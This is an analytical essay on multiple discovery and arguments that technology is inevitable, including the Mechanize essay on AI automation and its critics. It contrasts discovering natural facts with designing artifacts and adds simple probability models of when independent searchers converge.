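# Discovery of natural facts versus design of artifacts in arguments for inevitability

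## The argument that repeated discovery makes progress inevitable

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out the calculus. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers describing nearly the same telephone. Anthropologists and sociologists have collected such cases for more than a century, and many of them have concluded that if several people were close to making an advance, it did not depend on any one of them and would have come anyway.

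Some writers extend this conclusion to technology as a whole, holding that its course is inevitable. They often add that attempts to ban or redirect a technology can at best delay it. One objection is that discovering a natural fact differs from designing an artifact. Two astronomers who correctly compute a planet's orbit must agree, but two engineers who need a lamp can design different ones, because many designs will work. If the objection is right, the repeated discovery of facts about nature is poor evidence of when a technology arrives or what form it takes.

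### Terms, with a light bulb as the example

An *artifact* is a thing or procedure that people make to serve a purpose, such as a machine, a script, software or a light bulb. A light bulb works because of a *natural regularity*, a fact or law that holds no matter who investigates it. Here, an electric current heats the wire it passes through, and a hot enough wire glows.

The *function* of an artifact is what it is for, which for an electric lamp is producing light from electricity. Its *operating principle* is how it achieves that function. An incandescent bulb heats a filament until it glows, while arc lamps, fluorescent tubes and LEDs use other principles. Its *form* is the particular arrangement, materials and dimensions used to carry out the principle. The form of an incandescent bulb includes the filament's shape and material, the voltage and the base.

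A *multiple* is an advance that two or more people or groups made independently, and a *singleton* is one that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group made. The incandescent bulb can be either, depending on how it is described. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose book chapter *Convergence* (2010) defends a version of the inevitability thesis, cites three historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. At the level of operating principle, the bulb is a multiple. But the 23 bulbs differed in filament, wires, strength of current and base, and at the level of form Edison's bulb is a singleton. Anyone who counts multiples has to pick a level of description first, and a coarser level will yield more multiples.

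People discover something "independently" when they don't copy each other, though they may share influences. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection. *Convergence* means reaching the same result from starting points that are independent in this sense. Its usual opposite in this debate is *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on events or choices that could have gone otherwise.

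### The argument in steps

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. With its silent steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. In a great many cases several people, working independently, made the same advance, often within a few years of one another.
2. Chance does not explain so many coincidences. The discoverers drew on the same stock of knowledge and tools and faced the same problems, and this shared situation brought the advance about.
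3. Had any one of them died young or gone into another trade, somebody else would have made the advance soon afterwards.
4. Singletons are no exception. Other people were on the way to them and stopped when they heard the news.
5. What holds for discoveries of natural facts holds for artifacts as well.
6. Any given technology would therefore have come anyway.

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber supplied the first three steps. In *The Superorganic*, Kroeber (1917) set out to show that civilization has causes of its own, separate from heredity and individual genius. He argued that if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin of an illness, others close behind them would have done their work almost at once. "The whole history of inventions is one endless chain of parallel instances," he wrote, and he listed many examples, including oxygen, the planet Neptune, the telephone, the steamboat, anaesthetics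 and the South Pole, which two parties reached in the same summer. He did not separate things that already existed, such as oxygen and Neptune, from things that people had to design, such as the telephone and the steamboat.

Kroeber's main example was Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of heredity in 1865 to almost no notice. Three botanists rediscovered them within weeks of each other in 1900. Kroeber concluded that the laws could have been discovered only in 1900, which ignores Mendel's own discovery 35 years earlier. The three rediscoveries are good evidence of when biologists were ready to use the laws, but Mendel's work shows that someone could discover them much sooner.

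In a reply published the same year, *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, Kroeber's colleague Edward Sapir remarked that Kroeber had shrewdly drawn his examples from inventions and scientific theories. A certain inevitability is easy to defend in those fields, and Sapir attributed it largely to the "fixity, conceptually speaking, of the objective world" rather than to any social force. The case would have been harder to make for religion, philosophy and art. This is an early source of the objection from design, though Sapir grouped inventions with theories instead of separating the two.

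In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas expanded Kroeber's list into a catalogue of about 150 multiples. In a passage that Kelly quotes, they asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The 1924 review *Social Change* similarly summarised Ogburn's wider theory as holding that an existing culture makes inventions possible and "in fact inevitable" because it gives inventors their materials and concepts.

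The fourth step comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who argued in 1961 that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that singletons need explaining. Researchers who learn that someone has beaten them to a result tend to drop the work, so the second discovery never enters the record. Surveys of scientists lend this some support. Kelly reports one from 1974 in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic researchers whether others had ever anticipated their work: 46 per cent said once or twice, and 16 per cent said three times or more. Forestalled multiples are therefore common among scientists, but this does not show that every singleton is one. That universal claim is hard to test because it predicts that no second discoverer will appear in the record. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Merton also observed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple,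 which people had proposed repeatedly since the early nineteenth century.

Merton's statement of the thesis includes a condition that later users often leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Kroeber also came to hedge, and Kelly quotes his later warning that nothing had predetermined "from the beginning of time" that somebody in Germany would discover type printing about 1450. In this version, the inevitability is conditional. An electric railroad will appear given the railroad, the motor and enough people who want one, but the thesis doesn't settle whether there had to be railroads or people with that wish.

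### Occurrence, timing, order and form

"It would have come anyway" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

| Claim | Applied to the electric lamp | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Somebody would have made one at some point | Nothing, until the claimant names a deadline |
| Timing | Somebody would have made one by about 1880, within a stated margin | A long wait between the prerequisites and the lamp, or between one inventor and the next |
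| Order | The lamp had to come after the generator and before the transistor | Separate histories with a different sequence |
| Form | The lamp had to be a glowing filament in an evacuated glass bulb | Rival designs that would have worked about as well |

The claims are partly linked. If every technology had a fixed date, the order would be fixed too, but if the dates are fixed only to within twenty years, technologies that fall within that margin could arrive in any order. A fixed order doesn't fix the dates, since the whole sequence could run a century late. The form a technology takes doesn't follow from any of the other three claims.

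Multiples bear most directly on timing. The interval between two independent discoveries roughly measures how much longer the world would have waited if the first discoverer had failed. Multiples provide almost no evidence about the order of discoveries, because Bell and Gray, for example, shared the same sequence of earlier inventions. Testing order requires comparing societies that had no contact with each other.

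Kelly, a committed believer in inevitability, holds that the microphone, the laser and the transistor were inevitable in roughly the era in which they appeared, but that their circuits, materials and dimensions were not. He illustrates this with a pyramid from the inventor Danny Hillis. Thousands of people think of using electricity for light, perhaps a thousand imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the details, ten build a lamp that works, and one gets the world to adopt it. Hillis offered these numbers as a metaphor, and they show that few people finish, not that the finished designs differ. The numbers would fall in the same way if all ten working lamps were identical. Kelly's view is better supported by the differences among the 23 earlier bulbs.

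Each of the four claims can be a claim of certainty or of likelihood. A catalogue of multiples, however long, is evidence about likelihood. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make the same distinction among people who expect artificial intelligence to transform society. The "strong" camp calls the transformation inevitable, and the "weak" camp calls it probable. They argue that the dispute depends mainly on beliefs about how history and technology develop, and much less on technical knowledge.

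### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a sweeping statement of the thesis, covering the occurrence, order and form of technologies. It claims that whatever people now choose, humanity will arrive at much the same technologies, in much the same order and "in roughly the same way". The three authors work at Mechanize, a company that sells automation and aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable".

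They picture technology as a tree in which each invention rests on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before someone could generate electricity. They say this tree is "discovered, not forged". As evidence, they cite inventions that more than one person made independently, including the telephone, the jet engine and a process for smelting aluminium. They also cite similarities between societies that had no contact, such as Aztec Mexico and Spain, and note that the language model GPT-4 was trained soon after enough computing power became available. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They acknowledge that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia and on papyrus in Egypt, so "in roughly the same way" is best read as a claim about operating principles that leaves materials and details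 open.

They then turn to technologies that people did restrain. They argue that nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal and gas could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to bring anyone an advantage, so in their view one generation without it proves little. They conclude that societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, which is a narrower rule than their opening one. They think full automation is such a technology because a machine that needs no human worker is not limited by human effort, as a tool is.

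Merton made inevitability conditional on enough people taking up a problem. Barnett and colleagues add the premise that the incentives created by competition will ensure that they do. Cases of multiple discovery do not support this premise, because they show only what happened once people were already searching.

The essay is also imprecise about timing. It claims that barriers "only delay the inevitable" and that the one real choice left is whether to hasten it. Yet repeated independent discoveries are strongest as evidence about timing. If technologies appear soon after they become possible, a company can do little to hasten them. But if Mechanize can bring full automation forward substantially, the date depends on what people decide to work on, as the essay's critics say.

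### Replies to the essay

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers the essay section by section and names the doctrine after John Calvin's teaching on predestination. Drago has a commercial interest of his own, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people competitive. He grants that one technology opens the way to another and that many people then see the next step at the same time, but he denies that this settles the order in which technologies are developed. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes, and in the same way people can build software that defends computers without first building software that attacks them.

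This is a good reply to the tree argument, because dependencies rule out some sequences but leave many open. In the essay's own examples, lenses come before telescopes and generators before electric lamps. These four items can be arranged in 24 orders, and six of those respect both dependencies, including one with electric lamps before any lens. Barnett and colleagues would answer that incentives determine which of the remaining orders occurs. Drago's counter-examples, the Moon landings and the subsidies that supported renewable energy until it could compete on cost, show that governments have moved technologies earlier in the order. However, the essay exempts technologies that have substitutes, as renewable energy does, and neither case shows that the technology would never have come otherwise. Drago's reply therefore weakens the claims about the order and timing of technologies, but not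 the claim that they will eventually arrive.

Under the heading "Technology is invented", he seems to deny the fifth premise, that design resembles discovery. But his examples there are mostly of technologies that people lacked, lost or left unused, such as the wheel in Mexico, Roman concrete, and a Greek geared computer of the second century BC that had no equal until at least the fourteenth century AD. That gap of some 1,500 years counts against the view that inventions arrive promptly, but it does not show that a second inventor would have been free to build the computer differently.

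Drago also charges that the thesis is unfalsifiable. Its believers can say that a society without a technology needs more time, or that a technology a society rejected offered no decisive advantage. The charge holds against the bare claim that a technology will eventually appear, because that claim sets no deadline. It also holds against appeals to "decisive advantage" when adoption is the only test of advantage. For cloning, though, Barnett and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on adoption, the slow return. Claims about order and form can also be refuted, as Drago assumes in using counter-examples such as Mexican carts. The same claim can't be both unfalsifiable and refuted, so Drago's two complaints are consistent only if the first concerns a weak claim that no evidence could contradict and the second concerns strong claims that the record does contradict.

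Other critics of the essay argue that a few people and moments matter far more than the rest, so a slight change at the right point alters the course of history. Their leading example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. This example does not refute the third premise as usually stated, because that premise concerns the loss of one inventor among several, and Petrov invented nothing. But it does show that the premise assumes a second inventor will survive whatever kills the first, whereas a war could kill both and destroy the libraries.

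The same critics add that delays of a few centuries in some advances hold up later ones that depend on them, and that these delays compound until histories diverge. Multiple independent discoveries are evidence against this, because if the leader is lost, a rival a few months behind can make the same discovery with little delay. Delays would compound only where no rival is close, and the critics do not say how often that happens.

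### The objection from design

These replies hardly touch the fifth premise, which extends the argument from facts to artifacts. Two astronomers, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, predicted Neptune independently. Kelly notes that they calculated different orbits, which happened to coincide in 1846. But there was only one planet to find, and further observation would have corrected anyone's errors about it. A lamp-maker has no such single target, because physical laws rule out lamps that do not work but do not determine which working design gets made. Kroeber's entries for oxygen and Neptune therefore do not support his entry for the steamboat, which counts as one invention with several inventors only because the list describes it in such general terms.

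Barnett and colleagues offer an answer of sorts to this objection when they claim that there is often only one efficient method. They point out that the eyes of vertebrates and those of octopuses and their relatives evolved separately but share a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago replies that spiders have eight eyes and that millions of species survive by other means. Each side has chosen animals that support its case. The objection holds if physics and cost leave many workable designs, but it fails if they leave only one, because designers are then in the same position as astronomers.

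Even then it does not weaken all four claims equally. It weakens the claim about form most, since people who can choose freely among designs can choose the form. Its effect on the claim about timing is less clear. The more ways there are to get light from electricity, the better the chance that somebody soon finds one, so freedom of design could make the arrival of a *function* more predictable while making the *form* less so. The claim about timing is threatened instead by the need for demand, because a lamp does not exist until someone wants one enough to build it, whereas Neptune existed whether or not anyone wanted a planet.

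## Where discovering ends and inventing begins

The objection from design depends on a distinction between discovering and inventing. Economists who measure invention also need this distinction to decide what to count. In *Inventive Activity*, Kuznets (1962) defined a technical invention as a new combination of available knowledge about the material world, in a device that could be useful in economic production. It must also take more than ordinary mental effort. He excluded works of art and social inventions such as the modern corporation. A discovery adds to the knowledge that inventors combine.

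He then raised objections to his own distinction. He thought that describing discovery as unveiling something that already exists implies an indefensible theory of scientific knowledge. Scientists do collect facts such as melting points and the outlines of coasts. But when they "discover" a theory they are inventing it, because they devise the order it gives to the facts, even though observation tests the result. Some discoveries also go into use without further invention, and many inventions reveal new facts.

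Kuznets still kept the distinction, for four reasons. Nobody has to ask whether a discovery is practical, since any tested knowledge might turn out to be useful. Most discoveries have no immediate use, and scientists are not looking for one. Scientists and inventors differ in occupation, institution and motive. And discoveries are usually general, so one can support many inventions. He added that since at least the later nineteenth century, discoveries had far outnumbered the inventions that drew on them. Those inventions often came long after the discoveries, while others came before the science that explains them.

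Most of this concerns the economics of research, and it would hold even if engineers had no more choice about what they found than astronomers do. But the difference in institutions does affect the evidence. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, points out that several scientific teams can share credit, for instance when a journal prints very similar papers side by side, while inventors of technology have no such arrangement. The loser of a patent race therefore has a reason to change or drop the design, which leaves fewer close duplicates in the record.

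The objection can use Kuznets's point that discoveries are general. If one fact can support many devices, agreement about the fact does not settle which device people build. The lags between discovery and use also show that knowing a regularity does not fix when somebody puts it to work.

### Polanyi's test of success and failure

Kuznets remarks in passing that a patented invention must "work", that is, do what its inventor claims. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, had already used that requirement to distinguish devices from laws of nature in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Every object obeys the laws of nature without exception, but a device can carry out its "operational principle" well, badly or not at all. A lamp whose filament snaps has failed, though it still obeys every law of physics.

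Physics explains the snap as well as the glow, but it can't establish that one is a success and the other a failure, because that depends on what people want from the object. Polanyi concluded that someone with a complete physical and chemical description of a machine, but no idea of its purpose, would not know that it was a machine. He also noted that a change in prices can make an invention worthless. If fuel became a hundred times more expensive, people would scrap most engines, even though the physics would still be true.

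This is a better test than Kuznets's definition, since it depends only on whether a thing could fail at a purpose, which a melting point cannot. But the test does not show how many designs will meet a given purpose, and the objection from design depends on that number. A theory can also fail at its purpose of explaining and predicting what people observe, so Kuznets's worry about invented theories applies to this test too.

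### Whether science could have succeeded with different results

In *Scientific Discovery and the Rate of Invention*, Siegel (1962) wanted social theorists to treat discovery and invention separately. He complained that sociologists and anthropologists treated both as new combinations of cultural elements, which seemed to need only someone to trigger them. He defined discovery traditionally, as "wresting a secret from nature". Yet he allowed that an explanation may require scientists to invent concepts or models, which he called "convenient mental fictions". If that is right, two sciences could perhaps both succeed and still disagree.

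The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking gave this dispute its usual form in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). An inevitabilist holds that any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would reach equivalent results. A contingentist holds that a different science could have been just as successful, by its own standards, with results that are not equivalent. Both sides can accept that scientists might never have asked a given question. A civilisation without particle accelerators would not have found quarks, but this is compatible with inevitabilism because the inevitabilist's claim is conditional in the same way as Merton's claim about multiples.

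Hacking's main example of contingentism was *Constructing Quarks* (1984) by Andrew Pickering, a physicist who became a sociologist of science. Pickering argued that physicists could have developed a successful physics without quarks. His argument starts from the fact that experimenters must routinely decide which events are signal and which are background. In the 1960s, physicists studying neutrinos saw events that could have been evidence for "neutral currents", a kind of interaction that few of them expected, and attributed them to stray neutrons. In 1973 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated the neutron background differently and accepted similar events as evidence for neutral currents. By then a promising new theory required neutral currents. Pickering held that both ways of handling the background could reasonably be challenged, and that physicists settled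 on the one that fitted the theory they wanted to pursue.

The example shows that theory helped determine when physicists accepted neutral currents. It is weaker evidence that they could have done without them indefinitely. The events were on film in both decades, and later experiments with different detectors also found neutral currents. To keep doing without them, physicists would have had to explain away more and more data.

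Inevitabilists often challenge their opponents to produce a rival science that works as well as the existing one or drop the claim. Léna Soler, who edited *Science As It Could Have Been* (2015) with Emiliano Trizio and Pickering, argues there that contingentists need not accept this demand. A rival physics would take thousands of people decades to build, and the success of the present one removes the reason to fund it. Merton similarly explained why some discoveries have no second discoverer by saying that news of the first discovery stopped others from making it. Both explanations are plausible, but both also excuse the lack of evidence that would settle the matter.

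Standard quantum mechanics has something close to a real rival. In 1927 Louis de Broglie presented a version in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, and David Bohm worked it out fully in 1952. For ordinary experiments on slow-moving particles, it gives the same predictions as the standard theory, which assigns no such positions. The philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists could have adopted this version first if a few events in the 1920s had gone differently. If he is right, textbooks could have described the world quite differently even though the experimental results would have been the same.

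### Measured facts and the theories that organise them

The two versions of quantum mechanics suggest that "discovery" covers both measured facts and the theories that organise them. The speed of light is a measured fact. Siegel notes that Albert Michelson refined his mechanical measurements of it for half a century, and that later workers got far more accurate values with radar, radio waves, molecular vibrations and atomic clocks. Reading any instrument requires a theory of how it works, as Pickering could fairly reply, but these instruments depend on such different principles that a mistake in one theory is unlikely to push all of them towards the same number.

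Relativity is a theoretical example. Kelly reports that the physicist Wilhelm Wien proposed Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein for a joint Nobel Prize, arguing that Lorentz had first found the mathematical content and Einstein had reduced it to a simple principle. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson judged that neither Lorentz nor Henri Poincaré made Einstein's leap even after reading his paper. So for a time, only Einstein had the theory that physicists now attach to equations others had also found. Isaacson thought somebody else would have found the theory, but not for at least ten years. Kelly claims from this that the greatest genius runs ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years", which treats Isaacson's minimum as an estimate.

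Oxygen, which is also on Kroeber's list, divides in the same way. Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele produced the same gas by different methods, and anyone who repeated their work would have got it too. But Priestley took it to be air that had lost its phlogiston, a substance chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier made it an element in a new theory of combustion, and this new chemistry was much less clearly a multiple discovery than the gas was.

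The objection from science therefore succeeds against the simple rule that scientists find and engineers make, but it does not help anyone who wants to extend inevitability to artifacts. They would need to show that designing a lamp is like locating a planet. Showing that a theory of physics is partly invented, as a lamp is, weakens the case for inevitability in science without strengthening it in technology.

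Whether two scientific discoveries count as the same also depends on how specifically they are described, as it does for light bulbs. In the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) requires only that the results be "similar", without specifying how similar. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) use a more definite standard in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently replaced the same earlier work in later researchers' citations, and they treated such papers as functionally equivalent. They found that breakthroughs typically come as multiples. However, two papers can replace the same predecessor with different theories, so the count is good evidence that somebody would have filled the gap, but weaker evidence that everyone would have filled it with the same idea.

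### Gilfillan's equivalent inventions

Engineers often meet the same need with different devices. The American sociologist Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, distinguishes duplicate inventions, in which several people reach the same goal by identical methods, from equivalent inventions, in which they reach it by different methods. *The structure of invention* (2007) places him in a small group of writers of the 1920s and 1930s, including Ogburn, who reacted against the idea that inventions come from lone geniuses.

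Gilfillan gives the example of James Watt, who wanted to use a crank to turn the back-and-forth motion of his steam engine into rotation but found that someone had patented its use in a steam engine. Watt devised a substitute, the "sun-and-planet" gear, in which one toothed wheel travels around another. It worked and had one merit besides avoiding the patent. But Watt went back to the crank when the patent expired, and Gilfillan had never heard of anyone using the gear since. In a larger case, the wartime effort to make an explosive from uranium, researchers started on five methods and completed three.

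Watt's gear shows that two designs can both work without being equally good. A list of designs that worked therefore does not refute the claim by Barnett and colleagues that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. A counterexample needs designs close enough in merit that people free to choose might have settled on either. Gilfillan himself thought that the best method was slightly more likely than its rivals to reach the patent stage first, because inventors would see that it was the best.

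Gilfillan also discusses a survey in which patent attorneys in Los Angeles asked firms and individuals whether they had ever tried to design around somebody else's patent. Of those asked, 161, or 57 per cent, said yes. In 114 of 187 answers about the outcome, respondents claimed that the new device was better than the patented one. If those answers were accurate, a better alternative to the first workable design would often have been available. Gilfillan called the evidence suspect because the attorneys had chosen whom to ask and the respondents were judging their own work. He could not find in his own files one inherently worthwhile invention made to get around a patent.

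A choice between about equally good alternatives can still have large effects later. Kuznets compares two ways of making steel, the Bessemer converter and the open-hearth furnace. He suspected that the Bessemer converter had solved the harder technical problem, but the open-hearth furnace became the basis of modern steelmaking and of a long series of further improvements.

How common duplicate inventions are depends on how strictly one defines them. In Gilfillan's day, about 2.5 per cent of American patent applications led to "interference" proceedings, which the Patent Office held when two or more applications overlapped at least in part. Yet Gilfillan estimated that about 91 per cent of inventions are duplicated, at least in their early stages. He started with the third of ideas brought to a patent attorney that went on to the Patent Office, of which 57 per cent got through. He then multiplied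 by 48 per cent for patents that went to court, which left 9 per cent as unduplicated.

By his own account, courts threw out 48 per cent of litigated patents, so he should have multiplied by 52 per cent. Correcting this lowers the estimate only to about 90 per cent. A more serious problem is that attorneys, examiners and courts also rejected ideas for being too easy, and an easy idea has not necessarily occurred to somebody else already. Few patents reached a court, so those that did may also have been unusually weak. The gap between 2.5 and 91 per cent mostly reflects the choice of standard.

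According to Ballandonne's *On Geniuses and Heroes* (2017), Gilfillan held that equivalent inventions, like duplicates, show that no particular inventor is ever necessary, and that a social scientist must see the progress of invention as "quite impersonal". He did not use equivalents as an argument against inevitability. If five methods can each produce the explosive, losing one team hardly affects whether someone will produce it, though which method they will use isn't settled.

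### Kelly's types and the incandescent lamp

Kelly uses a comparison from biology to support his view that only the general type of an invention is inevitable. The type is like an archetype, which is ordained, and each version is like a species, which is contingent. On this view, the incandescent bulb was inevitable but its tungsten coil was not, and the 23 lamps before Edison's were attempts at the same generic bulb. The rival national claims that Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists fit this view: Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia.

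The 23 lamps are good evidence that many people had the idea of a glowing conductor in a bulb, but they don't show that electric lighting had to be incandescent, because the list includes only incandescent lamps. Arc lamps, which make light by passing a current across a gap between two carbon rods, were lighting streets in Paris in 1878, the year before Edison's first successful bulb. To show that inventors converged on the incandescent principle, Kelly would need to count everyone who tried to make electric light and work out what share of them chose to heat a filament.

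The later history of the lamp also fits Kelly's division poorly. Edison's 1879 bulb had a filament of carbonised thread. Lamp-makers switched to tungsten in the early twentieth century because it has the highest melting point of any metal, and a hotter filament turns more of its energy into visible light. Anyone who kept looking for a better metal filament was likely to end up with tungsten, so a detail that Kelly counts as accidental was tightly constrained. The incandescent principle, which he calls inevitable, has largely given way to the LED.

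Other details depended on the rest of the system. Edison wanted a thin filament of high resistance because he planned to supply many lamps from one central station, and high resistance reduced the copper he needed in the mains. An inventor who meant to run a few lamps from a battery had no such reason. Details could also matter outside lighting. Siegel mentions that Swan's artificial-fibre filament was no good for lamps but pointed the way to rayon.

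### Whether Kelly's thesis can be tested

Any invention will look repeated if the description is broad enough. Gilfillan goes further in his history of the ship, which Ballandonne quotes. He claims that a "great invention" such as the steamship has no existence "outside of our habits of speech and thought", since the word covers a vast and indefinite collection of improvements, and that people are still inventing the steamship. If so, calling the steamship inevitable does not identify any definite event that had to happen.

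Kelly's method rules out little, as his use of it on fiction shows. He argues that the outline of *Harry Potter* was inevitable in Western culture by the 1990s, and cites earlier stories that J. K. Rowling says she had not read. One had an orphaned boy wizard with glasses called Larry Potter, another a dark-haired English boy who receives an owl, a third a school for young wizards, and a fourth a gateway on a railway platform. As Kelly describes them, none of these stories had all the features. He assembled the outline from parts of different books, and he knew which parts to look for because *Harry Potter* already existed. A reader with a large enough library could do the same for almost any novel.

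The same problem affects a finding that would otherwise be strong evidence against the objection from design. Kelly quotes the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied catalogues of multiples and concluded that mathematics shows more apparent inevitability than the physical sciences, and that technology appears "the most determined of all". If designers are freer than discoverers, technology should have come last. But the catalogues list inventions under headings as broad as "steamboat". Technology may have come first because inventors have little choice, or because such a broad heading covers many different machines, and the ranking alone cannot show which. A broader heading also makes it more likely that people working independently will match by chance.

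Kelly concedes that convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result despite any disturbance. That is the right standard for a claim of certainty, but a claim of likelihood needs less, provided that its author fixes the description before looking at the record and says what would count against it. "Most people who set out to make electric light before 1880 tried to heat a conductor in a closed bulb" meets this standard, because a historian could count the people who worked on arc lamps instead and find the claim false. "The generic light bulb was inevitable" can't be tested this way as long as its defender can decide afterwards how generic the bulb has to be.

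### A scale from measured quantity to form

All these cases differ in how many answers would have satisfied a given description. That number does not change sharply between science and technology, so a graded scale fits the evidence better than a two-way split.

| Level | Two people agree if | Room for a different answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Their values match within the error of their instruments | Almost none | The speed of light |
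| Law | Their formulas give the same predictions | Mostly notation and derivation | The equations that both Lorentz and Einstein had |
| Theory | They explain the facts in the same terms | Some, and philosophers dispute how much | The two versions of quantum mechanics |
| Operating principle | Their devices achieve the function in the same way | Often several answers | Filament, arc or LED |
| Form | Their devices share materials and dimensions | Usually a great many answers | The filament, voltage and base of a bulb |

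The table omits function because function is the problem that designers set out to solve, and whether two people take up the same problem depends on what they want. The order of the rows is only a tendency, since physics can restrict a detail of form more tightly than it restricts the operating principle above it, as it does with tungsten. Some things, such as algorithms, belong to more than one row. An algorithm has a purpose, like a machine, but mathematics determines whether it gives the right answer.

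Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the invention of the steamboat: Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symington. All five used steam to move a boat. Jouffroy, Symington and Fulton did it with paddle wheels, while Rumsey pumped a jet of water out of the stern and Stevens tried screw propellers in 1804. On the scale, the steamboat is therefore a multiple with five inventors at the level of function, but only three of them shared an operating principle.

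## Models of when separate searchers reach the same result

The five steamboat inventors form ten pairs. All ten match in function, but only three match in operating principle. The share of matching pairs is a simple measure of convergence, and a short formula gives its expected value.

### The chance that two searchers match

Suppose a problem has several possible solutions and a searcher reaches solution *i* with probability pᵢ. Two searchers who work independently and have the same probabilities will both reach solution *i* with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Adding this up over all the solutions gives the chance that they match:

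match probability = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

| Possible solutions | Probability of each | Match probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Five, equally likely | 0.2 each | 0.20 |
| Five, with one favourite | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | about 0.52 |

The search for Neptune was close to the case in the first row. According to the objection from design, lamp-makers belong in the second. In the third row, all five designs work, but two searchers agree more than half the time because something, perhaps cost or habit, draws most searchers to the same design. Drago shows that many designs work for animal eyes, but this doesn't show that designers will rarely agree, because agreement also depends on how evenly designers are spread across the working designs.

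The match probability rises whenever someone merges categories. If all five designs are lamps and a historian records only "a device that makes light from electricity", the five probabilities add up to 1 and a match is certain. Descriptions can also be less general than this. *The structure of invention* gives the principle of every clock as counting the beats of a steady oscillator. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock match under that description, but not under one that mentions what oscillates.

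The formula also works in reverse. If 52 per cent of independent pairs match, the most popular design must have a probability between 0.52 and 0.72 (the square root of 0.52). This range estimates how often a new searcher would arrive at that design, but calculating it requires a record of the pairs that did not match, which catalogues of multiples leave out. With four searchers and five equally likely designs, any particular pair matches only 20 per cent of the time, but at least two of the four match 81 per cent of the time, so a cataloguer who records only the matches will find convergence in most cases.

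### How long the wait is for a second inventor

Suppose four teams are trying to make an electric lamp, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 0.1 per year, so one team alone would take ten years on average. Their combined rate is 0.4, so the first success comes after 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average. If the other three carry on independently, their combined rate is 0.3, and another working lamp follows about 3.3 years later on average.

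Repeating the first design takes much longer. If there are five equally likely designs, only a fifth of later successes will repeat the first one, which lowers the rate to 0.06 per year and raises the average wait to 16.7 years. This assumes the three teams keep producing new designs after each success. If each team stops after one, there is a 51 per cent chance that none of them repeats the first design.

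The time it takes for a second lamp to appear is informative whether or not the two lamps look alike. We can therefore learn about timing from the repetition of a function without learning anything about form.

A function can even be achieved sooner when more designs would work. Suppose each team's rate of 0.1 consists of 0.02 for each of the five designs. If physics ruled out four of them, and the teams could not speed up work on the fifth, the average wait for the first lamp would rise from 2.5 years to 12.5, and the match probability would rise from 0.20 to 1. The delay would be smaller if teams could move their effort from the ruled-out designs to the remaining one.

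Historical gaps between inventors also need correcting for the effect of news. If the other three teams heard of the first success after a year and gave up, only 26 per cent of races would produce a second inventor, with an average gap of about half a year. Without the first inventor, however, the invention would have come an average of 3.3 years later. A catalogue of gaps of a few months can therefore make inventors look more replaceable than they were.

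All of this takes Merton's condition for granted, that people have already taken up the problem. With no teams, the rate is zero.

### Searching by small changes

The match formula takes its probabilities as given. One possible source is the way the parts of a design affect each other, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied for genes in his NK model. In the model, as described in *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg 1997), an object has N parts, each in one of two states, so there are 2ᴺ possible designs. Each part's contribution to quality depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The modeller draws these contributions at random between 0 and 1, and the design's quality is their average.

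When a searcher changes one part of a design, the contributions of the parts that interact with it also change, so improving one part can make others worse. The searcher tries one change at a time and keeps it if overall quality rises. The search ends at a *peak*, a design that no single change can improve, even if a better design exists that differs in more than one part.

If the parts do not interact (K = 0), the best state of each part does not depend on the others. There is one peak, and every searcher reaches it from any starting point. With ten parts there are 1,024 designs, but the match probability is 1. Barnett and colleagues need this case, and it shows that a large number of conceivable designs is not an objection to their argument.

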